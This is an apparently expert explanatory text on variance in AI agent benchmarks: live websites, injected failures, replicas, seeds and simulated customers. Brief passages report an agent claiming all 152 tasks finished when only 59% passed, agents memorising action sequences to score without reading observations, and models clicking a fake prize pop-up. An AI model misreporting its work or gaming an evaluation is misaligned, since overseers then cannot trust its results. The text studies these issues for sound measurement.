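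*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. More than 75 of its tasks contain fixed dates, such as a request for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Once the date has passed, nobody can complete the task as written. Evaluators who repair such tasks choose different new dates, and the choice affects the difficulty. If the agent has to click through a calendar one month at a time, a stay eight months away takes eight more clicks than a stay this month.

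Live websites also vary with the visitor's location. The sports site ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its home page depending on the country, Amazon changes its language, and European visitors may first have to dismiss a cookie notice. Location adds no scatter to the scores of an evaluator who always tests from the same place, but it makes them differ from scores obtained elsewhere. Of the 11 published WebVoyager results that Akkil and colleagues compared, two came from tests in India, one came from a test in the United States, and eight were reported without a location.

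Bot detection can cause noise or drift. It causes noise when a site shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, on one visit but not the next. Over the years, more sites add such defences and tasks become harder to reach, which causes drift. The evaluator's own tests can make this worse, because a site that limits requests from one address may allow the first run and block the third. In three of the same 11 results, a CAPTCHA or a rate limit counted as a failure by the agent, and the other eight include no information on how these cases were scored.

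Desktop benchmarks share the problem when their tasks use the internet. OSWorld gives the agent a virtual machine, and restoring the machine's snapshot undoes the agent's changes to files and settings. But the snapshot doesn't contain the live websites that some tasks open. If a grader finds the chosen flight date by looking for a page element with a certain name, it will fail every correct attempt once the site's developers rename that element.

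### How many tasks the changes spoil

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings on how quickly tasks expire in Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks from 137 websites. *WebCanvas*, which introduced a live benchmark, found that 12% of the Mind2Web tasks it sampled expired within one year. A later study found that nearly half of the original tasks were outdated within two years. At a steady 12% a year, only 23% would have expired by then, so either the rate rose or the studies used different samples or definitions of an expired task.

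*WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to websites had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a newer live benchmark. The blocking rate may depend heavily on the team's network and browser, so another evaluator should remeasure it.

Most teams drop the tasks they consider impossible, but they disagree about which tasks those are. The developers of the agent Browser Use dropped 55 WebVoyager tasks and reported 89% on the remaining 588. The company Convergence dropped three and reported 82% on 640. According to Akkil and colleagues, many of the 55 tasks were difficult but not impossible. If Browser Use had failed all 55, its score on the full set would be about 81%, eliminating its 7-point lead over Convergence. Another company, Skyvern, made some tasks easier, for instance by asking for a recipe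 with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

*Emergence WebVoyager* replaces these private repairs with fixed rules. Each of its 535 tasks specifies the site the agent must use, and any dates are set a fixed number of days after the test. To keep tasks from depending on the time of day, it changes a search for locksmiths who are "open now" to a search for locksmiths open at 10 a.m. OpenAI's Operator agent passed 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager.

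Noise explains an unknown and perhaps small part of that 18-point gap, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy questions with harder ones, counted as a failure any attempt that used a different website, and had two people review each task. The comparison shows how much the rules of a live benchmark can change a score. Measuring the web's own effect would require the agent to repeat one fixed set of tasks on several dates.

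Changes to a site's content also make grading harder, because a stored answer may no longer be right. Live benchmarks therefore rely on people or language models to judge the result, and the best automatic graders for WebVoyager disagree with people on 20% to 40% of attempts. Browser Use had people recheck the attempts that its automatic grader had marked as failed or could not decide, but not the ones it had marked as passed. Such a recheck can only raise the score, because it corrects false fails but leaves false passes in place.

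### WAREX: failures injected on purpose

Real web failures are unpredictable, which makes it hard to measure how each one affects an agent. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) caused failures deliberately by placing a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy decrypts each response, can alter or delay it, and encrypts it again before it reaches the browser. The evaluator chooses the type of failure, the pages it affects and how often it occurs. This requires no changes to the code of the agent or the benchmark.

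The team tested three types of failure. In a network error, the page hung for ten seconds and then showed an error message. In a server error, the site returned the standard code 500. In a script failure, the proxy delayed the page's JavaScript by ten seconds, so some buttons and images were missing or did not work. In all three cases, a person would usually reload the page.

The team used three benchmarks: 660 tasks from WebArena, which hosts its own websites; all 112 tasks from REAL, which uses replicas of well-known sites; and the 643 tasks of WebVoyager, which run on live sites. They tested a different agent on each benchmark, but all three agents used GPT-4o, an older model. As a control, they first ran every benchmark through the proxy without adding any failures. Success rates were about the same as without the proxy, and attempts took roughly 10% longer. Otherwise, a drop in success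 rate could have come from the proxy itself, for instance because a site rejected its security certificate.

The table gives the share of tasks passed. In the columns marked "with advice", the agent had instructions to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Benchmark | No failure | Network error | Network error, with advice | Server error | Server error, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
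| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

The WebArena agent mostly gave up. Its average fell from 12.6 steps per task without failures to 3.2 after a network error, often because it reported the task as impossible. The WebVoyager agent kept trying, and its average rose from 17.1 steps to 24.4. When a page fails, WebVoyager's software sends the agent to Google, which probably helped after server errors but could not help when the whole connection seemed to be down.

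On WebArena, the advice recovered about two fifths of the loss from network errors and half of the loss from server errors. REAL has too few tasks to show whether the advice helped, since the changes were a loss of one task and a gain of two. The WebVoyager result needs caution because the article's text reports a gain of 0.25% for server errors, while its table implies a gain of 11 points.

Script delays lowered the agents' success rates on WebArena and REAL but not on WebVoyager. Kara and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the software that controls the browser. Agents that used Playwright did notably worse once a delay passed five seconds, while the agent that used Selenium tolerated delays of up to 30 seconds. Two equally capable agents could therefore have different false-fail rates on the same slow site, and this kind of error can reverse a ranking.

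These drops show how much a failure hurts, but not how often failures happen. If a share *r* of attempts meets a failure, and an agent passes at rate *p*₀ without one and *p*₁ with one, its score falls by

*r*(*p*₀ − *p*₁).

If network errors hit 2% of attempts at random, the WebVoyager agent would lose 0.8 points (0.02 × 40) and the WebArena agent less than 0.2. The loss is larger when failures are concentrated on one site. If one of WebVoyager's 15 sites is down for an afternoon, about 43 tasks become impossible, and an agent that normally passes 42% of them loses about 2.8 points.

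### Stored pages and self-hosted sites

The simplest copy is a set of stored pages. Mind2Web saved each page as it looked when a person carried out the task, and its grader compares the agent's next action with what that person did. The agent can't change the stored pages, so nothing needs to be reset between runs, and only the agent varies.

Stored pages are far less realistic than live websites because no program runs behind them. An agent that clicks on an unexpected link can't see what would have happened. The grader can also fail an agent wrongly, and it repeats the same error on every run. If the person used the search box and the agent reaches the same product through a menu, the grader marks the agent's action as wrong even though it would have worked.

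A self-hosted site, such as WebArena's shop or discussion forum, is a complete website running in a container on the evaluator's own machine. This keeps the software, layout and data constant, while the agent can still search, post messages and place orders freely. But these sites can be large and hard to set up. WebArena's copy of Wikipedia takes up 89 gigabytes, and Kara and colleagues left out the map tasks because they could not set up the map site.

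The evaluator resets the site by replacing the used containers with fresh ones from the stored images. This is slow on large sites, so evaluators may be tempted to reset only after many tasks. The order of the tasks then adds noise to the results. If one task asks the agent to post a review and a later one asks how many reviews the product has, the right answer to the second depends on whether the agent completed the first. Two agents working on one copy at the same time can interfere with each other in the same way, so each needs its own copy.

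Even with perfect resets, a busy host machine can delay pages, and graders can make mistakes. The copies also lack the real web's advertisements, cookie notices and bot detection, and WebArena normally starts the agent already logged in. In *WebHarbor*'s test of four small models on 226 WebArena tasks, scores fell by 1.8 to 4.9 points when the models had to log in with a username and password from the instructions.

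### Built replicas

A replica is a new website that imitates a real one. Developers build only the parts that the tasks need, so they can cover far more sites than they could host in full.

REAL has replicas of 11 popular sites, including Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn. Their content and behavior stay fixed, but they run on a commercial hosting service and the agent reaches them over the open internet, so a lost connection can still spoil an attempt. Like WebArena, REAL starts the agent in a logged-in state.

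*WebHarbor* covers 153 sites with 3,518 tasks. A coding agent explores each live site in a browser and writes a copy with its own database. People then compare the copy with the original and carry out the tasks. This review is needed because, in a pilot with 26 sites, 13 copies had visual defects such as mismatched images and 14 had broken or shallow functions. Builders also have to add near misses, such as a jacket in the right color at the wrong price, because a copy that stocked only the items mentioned in its tasks would make the answers obvious.

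Each replica site stores its accounts, orders and messages in one database file, and a reset restores the original file. The instructions for building the sites require the restored file to match the original byte for byte. A reset takes 6.7 seconds on average, so resetting before each of the 306 tasks in the test set adds about 34 minutes of machine time. The replicas use approximations or fixed pictures instead of interactive maps and live price displays.

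*WebHarbor* also includes scores for four agents on the live WebVoyager sites and on the replicas of those sites:

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | +10.2 |

The four agents rank in the same order in both columns, which *WebHarbor* presents as evidence that replicas can substitute for live sites. But two unrelated rankings of four agents would match by chance one time in 24. The gaps between agents also changed a great deal, with Qwen3-VL-235B leading GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites and by 1.7 on the replicas.

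Blocked pages and outdated tasks probably explain part of the increase. The replicas may also be easier, since the comparison covers the same sites but not necessarily the same tasks, and Qwen3-VL-4B's live score comes from another team's test.

In *WebForge*, language models build a small website for each task. Each site is a set of static pages that an evaluator can open without a server. The browser stores the shopping basket and other changes, so opening a new browser profile resets the site. Another model then adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and loading delays to make the pages more like the real web. Before a task enters the benchmark, an agent must replay the task's known solution in a real browser within 50 steps. Of 1,260 tasks, 934 passed this check.

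*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) gives every run its own web address, stored state and log, so that parallel runs can't affect each other. Its six mock sites record events such as "added to basket" with the item and quantity. The grader compares this log with the task's conditions, so the result doesn't depend on how the page looked or what the agent claimed. In one configuration, the agent declared all 152 tasks finished, but only 59% passed the log check. Evaluators who test on live sites have no such log, and they should not use the agent's own report instead.

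Tasks with dates can expire even on a frozen site, because booking forms reject days in the past. Before a run, *WebPageBench* moves all the dates in a task forward by the same number of days, so that the earliest is not in the past, and rewrites the instructions to match. A five-night stay keeps its length but may start on a different weekday or in a different month. *Emergence WebVoyager* sets its dates a fixed distance ahead, for example 20 days, which keeps the number of clicks more nearly constant. A replica could also avoid the problem by running on a simulated clock.

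The builders of a replica decide which difficulties it contains. Emelyanov and colleagues leave out bot detection, real payments and drift. *WebForge* adds disturbances, but only the kinds its builders thought of.

### One site in several versions

A frozen copy of a website can't show how an agent would cope with a redesign. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) therefore built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modeled on different eras of the web. The articles, products and tasks stay the same across all six. The oldest pages may have the search box at the bottom, and a modern version of the shop has pop-up advertisements.

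The effect was large for agents that work from screenshots. The table gives the success rates of two small models that saw screenshots with numbered marks on the clickable elements, averaged over three runs:

| Interface version | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

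Gemma leads on the three oldest versions and Qwen on the other three. An evaluator who tested one model before a redesign and the other after it could find either model ahead. If the site changed from version 3 to version 4 between the tests, Qwen would lead by 11 points if Qwen were tested second, and Gemma would lead by 7 points if Gemma were tested second. People succeeded 97.1% of the time on every version.

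When Qwen read the page's HTML code, its scores on the six versions ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%, and much of that range may be chance. Each version has 103 test tasks, so three runs give 309 attempts, and variation between runs produces a standard error of up to 2.4 points. With a standard error of 2.4 points, six equally difficult versions would differ by about 6 points from best to worst.

The study tested only small open models, and its website versions span several eras of web design, so a typical redesign would probably matter less. Evaluators can still use its method to check whether a result depends on one layout.

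### How to test on live sites

An evaluator can answer some questions only on the live web, such as whether an agent can use a site that has no replica. In those cases, the evaluator can remove much of the noise by planning the order of the runs and keeping careful records.

Shortly before the test, somebody has to check from the same region that every task is still possible. A person can carry out each task, or a script can replay a stored solution, as *WebForge* does for its own sites. The check also gives the grader an up-to-date answer. If a task has become impossible, Akkil and colleagues recommend removing it for everyone and recalculating all earlier scores without it.

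During the test, the agents should take turns on each task within the same hour. Suppose again that independent error and the error shared by all runs on one day each have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the agents run on different days, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (2² + 2²)) = 4.0 points.

If the two agents alternate, the error they share cancels, leaving √(2 × 2²), or 2.8 points. Without alternation, matching that precision would take two runs of each agent, all on separate days.

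The evaluator should choose at random which agent goes first on each task, because the first agent's visit can trigger a CAPTCHA for the second agent. Separate accounts prevent one agent's basket from appearing in the other's session. A pause between visits reduces the risk of hitting a rate limit.

For each attempt, the evaluator records the date and time, the region, the browser settings and the pages the agent saw, preferably as full screenshots or video. A proxy like the one in *WAREX* can also store the site's responses. These records let evaluators check later whether a page loaded properly. Unusually short or long attempts are worth checking first. On WebArena, injected network errors cut the average attempt to a quarter of its normal length, though the WebVoyager agent took more steps than usual.

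Evaluators should give blocked attempts a separate label. *Emergence WebVoyager* allows a retry only if something clearly outside the agent caused the failure, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or an outage, and never after an error by the agent or a bug in its software. A person may solve a CAPTCHA if the task can't continue otherwise. If an attempt remains blocked, the evaluator should publish the score both with and without that attempt, as for runs that a provider's safety filters stop.

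Websites often block different agents on different tasks, which leaves fewer tasks on which to compare them. When *WebHarbor* compared three agents, only 139 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks were valid for all three. If bot detection had blocked the same 38% of tasks for each agent, about 186 would have remained.

Leaving out a whole blocked site can also shift the score. Operator passed about 35% of its Booking.com tasks and all of its tasks on Apple's site. Without the 35 Booking.com tasks, its overall score would rise from 68.6% to about 71%, and without the Apple tasks it would fall to about 66%.

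An evaluator can detect drift between two test dates by rerunning an old agent with the same model version and software. If the old agent's score falls from 60% to 54% and a new agent scores 58% on the second date, the new agent may well be better, even though it scored below the old agent's original 60%. The evaluator needs several runs of the old agent on each date, because a change of a few points can also be due to chance.

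### Errors to remove or conditions to handle

Evaluators disagree about whether website failures should affect an agent's score. Akkil and colleagues want to minimize the influence of outages and CAPTCHAs so that scores reflect the agent. They also consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect an agent to get past a CAPTCHA on its own. Kara and colleagues argue that benchmarks with flawless websites give a false sense of reliability, since people also run into errors and usually just reload the page. Yuan and colleagues also argue that testing on clean sites overstates how robust agents are, but their main results don't compare the same tasks with and without the disturbances they add.

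The two sides are measuring different things. An evaluator who wants to know which agent is better at finding and booking a hotel needs *p*₀, the pass rate when the site works. For that purpose, an outage is an infrastructure error, and the right response is to repeat the attempt or move to a copy. A company that wants to know how often an agent will finish its customers' bookings needs

(1 − *r*)*p*₀ + *rp*₁,

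where *r* is again the share of attempts that meet a failure and *p*₁ the pass rate when one occurs. Here the outage belongs in the score, and so does a CAPTCHA, unless the customer will be there to solve it.

Tests on live websites and tests on copies can favor different agents. Suppose agent A passes 60% of tasks on a working site but only 10% when a page fails to load, while agent B passes 58% and 50%, respectively. A completes more tasks overall unless page failures affect more than about 4.8% of attempts, in which case B does.

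*WAREX* can supply *p*₁ for such a calculation, but *r* has to come from records of real use and will vary with the sites, the network and the hour. A live test combines all three quantities into one score, so if the score is low, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent is weak, the failures were frequent or the agent handled them badly.

Repeatability and realism therefore conflict less than they seem to. An evaluator can run each agent on a copy without failures and again with a fixed schedule of failures, identical for every agent, and report the two scores separately. Readers can then combine the two scores using their own failure rate. Results on hostile pages belong in a third score, because those pages test safety more than reliability. When Kara and colleagues added a pop-up with a fake prize to the REAL tasks, three models clicked to accept the prize on 87% to 98% of the tasks.

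Injected failures can't represent an unexpected redesign or a new kind of bot detection. An evaluator who reports results for real websites should therefore add a small live test, alternating between the agents, and check whether they rank in the same order as they did on the copies.

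## Controlling random simulators and simulated users

Many agents work in environments that are random by design. A trading simulator draws price movements, a card game shuffles the deck, and a robotics simulator moves the objects on a table. In customer-service benchmarks, a second language model plays the customer, and its wording changes between conversations. An evaluator can control most of a simulator's randomness by having the program repeat the same draws. A simulated customer is harder to control, and its mistakes can cause an agent that did everything right to fail.

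### Seeds, episodes and memorized actions

An episode is one pass through a simulator from start to end, such as one card game or one simulated year of trading. The simulator usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if the agent also takes the same actions, the whole episode repeats.

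Always running a simulator with the same seed makes faults easier to trace, but it doesn't test whether an agent can respond to events. An agent can succeed by replaying a list of actions that worked before, without reading any observations. Researchers ran into this problem with the Atari games that were a standard test for game-playing programs in the 2010s. The game software was deterministic, so a program could score well by searching for a good fixed sequence of button presses.

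*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) recommends a remedy called sticky actions. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorized sequence with 20 button changes plays out as planned only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰), while an agent that watches the screen can correct for a repeated press.

Language agents can memorize too, for example if they keep notes between attempts or if transcripts of earlier runs end up in a model's training data. Sticky actions are a poor remedy when a single action can place an order, because repeating the action would create a new fault. Varying the seed and keeping some seeds private is better.

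A score on a few seeds is also a small sample. Suppose an agent's score per episode has a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a variance of 400. Of this, 320 comes from differences in difficulty between seeds and 80 from variation between attempts at the same seed. As an estimate of performance on seeds in general, the average has these standard errors:

| Episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|
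| 5 seeds, one attempt each | 8.9 points |
| 5 seeds, ten attempts each | 8.1 points |
| 50 seeds, one attempt each | 2.8 points |

Repeating the same five seeds adds little, because the evaluator still doesn't know how the agent performs on other seeds. If developers adjust the agent while watching its results on those five, its score will be higher than it would be on other seeds, so the final test needs seeds they haven't used.

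### Giving two agents the same random draws

An evaluator who compares two agents can run both on the same seeds. If a market crashes in one episode, both agents have to trade through the crash, and much of the bad luck cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the average difference over *n* episodes is

(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*rs*₁*s*₂) / *n*,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the agents' scores and *r* is the correlation between their scores on the same seed. With different seeds for each agent, *r* is 0. If both standard deviations are 20, the variance is then 800/*n*. With shared seeds and *r* = 0.8, it falls to 160/*n*, so 20 shared episodes are as informative as 100 separate ones.

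To get this benefit, the evaluator has to subtract the scores seed by seed and calculate the standard error from those differences. With 100 shared episodes, the standard error is 1.3 points. An evaluator who treats the two sets of scores as unrelated would report 2.8 points and might dismiss a real difference as chance.

The gain shrinks when the agents act differently. Suppose a card game uses one generator for both the deck and the opponent's decisions. If one agent takes an extra card, that uses up a number, and every later number goes to a different event. The programmer can prevent this by giving each kind of event its own generator, or by calculating each draw from the seed, the event's name and the date. In a simulation with weather, for example, the weather on day 12 is then the same whatever the agents have done.

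Even perfectly matched draws can affect the agents differently. A storm on day 12 hurts only an agent with a ship at sea. If *r* falls to 0.2, the variance is 640/*n*, and sharing seeds reduces the number of episodes needed by only a fifth. In a market where one agent bets on rising prices and the other on falling ones, *r* may even be negative, which makes shared seeds worse than separate ones. A short pilot with shared seeds gives an estimate of *r*.

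### Virtual clocks and trace hashes

A seed doesn't control real time, so a slow model service can still make an agent miss a deadline, such as the expiry of an access token.

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided this with a virtual clock, a counter that the environment itself advances. Its 33 tasks test whether agents use items such as tokens and download links before they expire and pass them on unaltered. In one example, three links expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds of virtual time, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent can fetch all three if it starts with the ten-second link, but if it leaves that link until last, the link will have expired however fast the agent's model runs.

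One seed controls everything random in a task, including item order, token contents and small changes in timing. The researchers ran each reference solution on ten seeds to check the tasks, and all 330 runs passed. The tasks still depend on real time in one way, because each episode is limited to 600 seconds of wall-clock time.

Each episode's record also includes a trace hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the log. Logs that differ by even one character will almost certainly have different fingerprints, so an evaluator can check whether the environment behaved identically by replaying the same actions with the same seed and comparing the fingerprints. This works only if the log contains no real timestamps, which would change the fingerprint every time. When an agent makes a fresh attempt, a different fingerprint shows only that something changed, and the evaluator has to find the first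 difference between the logs to see whether the agent or the environment caused it.

Wang and colleagues compared repeated runs for 733 combinations of model and task, and 86.6% gave the same result every time. They attribute the variation in the rest to changes in the agents' strategies, mostly on a few tasks with tight deadlines or rate limits. The 86.6% is weak evidence that the environment is repeatable, and replaying recorded actions is a better test. A model that always fails a task also gives the same result every time, and several of the models passed almost nothing.

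### How the τ-bench family simulates a customer

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. Its private instructions describe who the customer is, what they want and what they know. The agent has the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. The grader compares the final database with the reference database and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information.

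*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer also has tools. If the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the model playing the customer has to call the tool that changes the setting on a simulated phone. The grader then checks whether the phone works.

A mistake by the user model can cause a correct agent to fail. Suppose the user model's instructions are to accept only a blue shirt, but it tells the agent that green is fine too. The agent orders a green shirt, and the database no longer matches the reference. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, describes user models that repeat a request the agent has already fulfilled. The agent carries it out again, and the extra database entries cause a mismatch.

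In *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), one user model said that a picture message had gone through, although the last check on the phone had failed. An agent that accepted this claim and ended the conversation would leave the phone broken. Re-judging can't reveal this kind of error.

Other mistakes make the task easier. The standard instructions tell the user model to wait until the agent asks for information, but many user models volunteer it. An agent that would have forgotten to ask for the phone number can still pass.

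### How often simulated customers make mistakes

Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations between a GPT-4.1 agent and a GPT-4.1 customer. The reviewers separated harmless errors from critical ones, which make the task impossible to complete. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the family, used a similar method.

| Conversations | Reviewed | With a critical user error |
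|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 100 | 13 (13%) |
| τ²-bench, retail | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| τ-Knowledge | 194 | 4 (2.1%) |

At a critical error rate of 12%, a perfect agent would score only 88% on average. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in telecom to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do. The difference between three and six critical errors in 50 conversations could easily be chance. The difference in total errors, 8 compared with 20, is better evidence of a real effect, although the tasks also differed.

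In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers found 4 wrong replies among 312, or 1.3%. This is a rate per reply, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table. If each conversation contained five replies and errors were independent, about 6% of conversations would include a wrong reply.

Jain and Sandhu used a language model to check 2,618 conversations against rules derived from the customer's instructions. The most common violation was telling the agent something too early, with 480 cases, but it changed the pass rate by only about 4 points on average. Departing from the customer's goal, with 134 cases, lowered the pass rate by about 51 points.

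The agent's score alone doesn't show whether the simulated customer behaved properly. Of the conversations that the agent passed, 24.4% contained a violation. On the telecom tasks, the agent scored 94.7% with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%.

These automatic checks miss some errors. The log showed that the customer had skipped a required action on the phone in 54 telecom conversations, 23 of which had passed every rule. An evaluator should therefore check the log of tool calls as well as the text.

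### Changing the user model

Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven user models. The effect was largest on the retail tasks, where scores ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%, and smallest on the banking tasks, where they differed by less than 5 points. They ran each user model only once per task, but the retail gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

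GPT-4o, an older agent, was also sensitive to the choice of simulated customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran it on the 115 retail tasks three times with each of four user models. Its average score ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Some of this gap may be chance, because the scores with each of those two customers had a standard deviation of more than 3 points across runs.

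The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL*, which reports a standard deviation of 2.2 points across user models and treats the choice of model as unimportant. But its agent completed 39.2% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5, and a 5.3-point difference would matter when comparing similar agents.

A change of customer can also alter the ranking of agents. *J-tau* (2026) compares two Japanese versions of τ-bench that give the user model different instructions. These are the retail scores of four agents, with the standard deviation over three trials:

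| Agent | J-tau | SEATau, Japanese version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.1 ± 2.3 | 69.0 ± 2.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.6 ± 1.8 | 74.9 ± 0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.7 ± 0.5 | 62.9 ± 3.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 49.1 ± 7.0 | 69.0 ± 1.0 |

Kimi-K3 trails gpt-oss-120b by 26.6 points on one version and leads it by 6.1 on the other. The customer's instructions may not explain the whole change, since the versions could also translate the tasks differently. But an evaluator who used only one version would have been too confident in the ranking because the spread between trials was small.

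### Changing the language

Chen's October 2026 τ-bench study, which had the scoring fault, was designed to test the effect of the customer's language. It ran every combination of 30 retail tasks, four agents, six user models and two customer languages (English and Chinese) three times, for a total of 4,320 episodes.

With the corrected verdicts, the customer's language made no clear difference to overall success. It did change how often one agent collapsed, which Chen defines as sending five or more consecutive replies of at most two tokens each, without using a tool. On the retail tasks, this agent collapsed in 6.5% of episodes with an English-speaking customer and 13.2% with a Chinese-speaking one. On 50 airline tasks the effect reversed, with 9.7% in English and 4.3% in Chinese. An evaluator who tested only one domain could have drawn the wrong general conclusion about Chinese.

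The language of the agent's own documents mattered more. When Chen translated the company rules, tool descriptions and error messages into Chinese, the same agent's collapse rate on the retail tasks fell from 9.8% to 1.8% and its success rate rose by 5.6 points (95% interval 0.5 to 10.7). Translating only the tool descriptions raised success by 9.6 points (5.1 to 14.2). The English runs were done earlier, and the provider doesn't guarantee that its models stay the same, so changes in the model may account for part of these differences.

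In the replay that corrected the verdicts, all 33,402 tool outputs matched the originals character for character. The database therefore behaved identically, and the variation between these episodes came from the language models.

Chen also built a set of checks for faulty graders and tested it by deliberately inserting faults. The checks caught 54 of 57 faults that changed the grader's behavior. One check re-judges a finished episode and requires the same final database as well as the same verdict. Another uses an empty episode, in which the agent only says goodbye. The original faulty setup had passed such an episode, so this check would have exposed the problem before the first of the 4,320 runs.

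### Simulated and real customers

A user model can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 user models. The models were more cooperative than the people and gave more information at the start. The researchers conclude that simulated users make agents look more successful than they are with real people.

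The size of the error varied between user models. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and measured the gap between the agent's success rate with each user model and its success rate with people. The average gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, 17.2 for GPT-5.1 and 22.0 for HumanLike-7B, a model trained to imitate people. Separate groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points on the same measure, only slightly less than the gap for the best simulated customers, though this comparison covers success rate alone.

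A weak user model can also make an agent look worse. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an agent succeeded in 61% of conversations with real people but in only 40% when the small model Llama 3.1 8B played the customer. Leaving out failures caused by the customer or the environment raised these figures to 75% and 53%. The gap stayed at about 20 points, so outright mistakes by the customer don't explain it.

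Seshadri and colleagues compared GPT-4o's results with real and simulated customers on 18 retail tasks, chosen so that its average success rate in five simulated runs was 50%. Its average success rate with people in the United States was 45.2%. On the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, but this improvement is partly a result of selecting tasks by their simulated results. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so GPT-4o would also have done better on some of these tasks in new simulated runs.

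Selection is a less likely explanation for the drop in the tasks that had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. These tasks succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, although there were only three of them.

The agent's success rate also differed between groups of real customers. It was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap is about twice the gap between simulated customers and the average American participant. A test with real people therefore needs participants who resemble the agent's future customers.

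### Running an evaluation with simulated customers

The evaluator should use the same user model, instructions and settings for every agent, and publish them with the score. Shared seeds help less here than in an ordinary simulator. Chen's provider, for example, offered no working seed. On a model that the evaluator hosts, a seed can fix the random draws, but the conversations diverge as soon as the agents write different replies. The evaluator can still give every agent the same tasks and the same stored first message from the customer.

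Another model can check each conversation for mistakes by the simulated customer, as in *EVA-Bench*, so that the evaluator can rerun the conversations that contain them. As with infrastructure errors, the decision to rerun must not depend on whether the agent passed. If the evaluator reran only failures, agents would keep passes they got because the customer said too much. An agent that writes confusing messages may also cause more customer mistakes, and replacing all those conversations would hide a real weakness, so the evaluator should publish the number of reruns for each agent.

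Repeating the test with one user model doesn't reduce the error that comes from choosing that model. In Jain and Sandhu's results, the agent's average score had a standard deviation of about 5 points across the seven user models, though some of that spread was chance. Running each agent with two or three user models shows whether the agents' ranking depends on the user model.

Simulating customers with several models needn't cost much. At August 2026 prices, running 375 conversations with each of Gemma-31B, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini as the customer would cost about $30 in total, excluding the agent's costs. Price is also a poor guide to quality. Sonnet 4.6 cost ten times as much per conversation as Gemma-31B but followed all its instructions in 78% of conversations, compared with 85% for Gemma-31B.

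If the agents still rank differently with different user models, more simulated conversations won't show which ranking applies to real customers. The evaluator then needs a test with real people, which can be kept small by using the tasks on which the user models disagree most. Results on those tasks help the evaluator choose between the user models, but they give a poor estimate of the agents' overall success rate, which requires a random sample.

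## Choosing how many runs to make, and when

The right number of runs depends on what each run costs, how much scores vary, and the smallest difference the evaluator needs to detect. Timing also matters because runs made close together can share the same error.

### How much scores vary on SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026), which tested three models with two scaffolds (the agent software around a model) at two temperature settings. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Devstral-2's scores with one scaffold at temperature 0 ranged from 60.6% to 66.6%.

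A range tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation is a better basis for planning. The table gives the average pass rate and the standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points:
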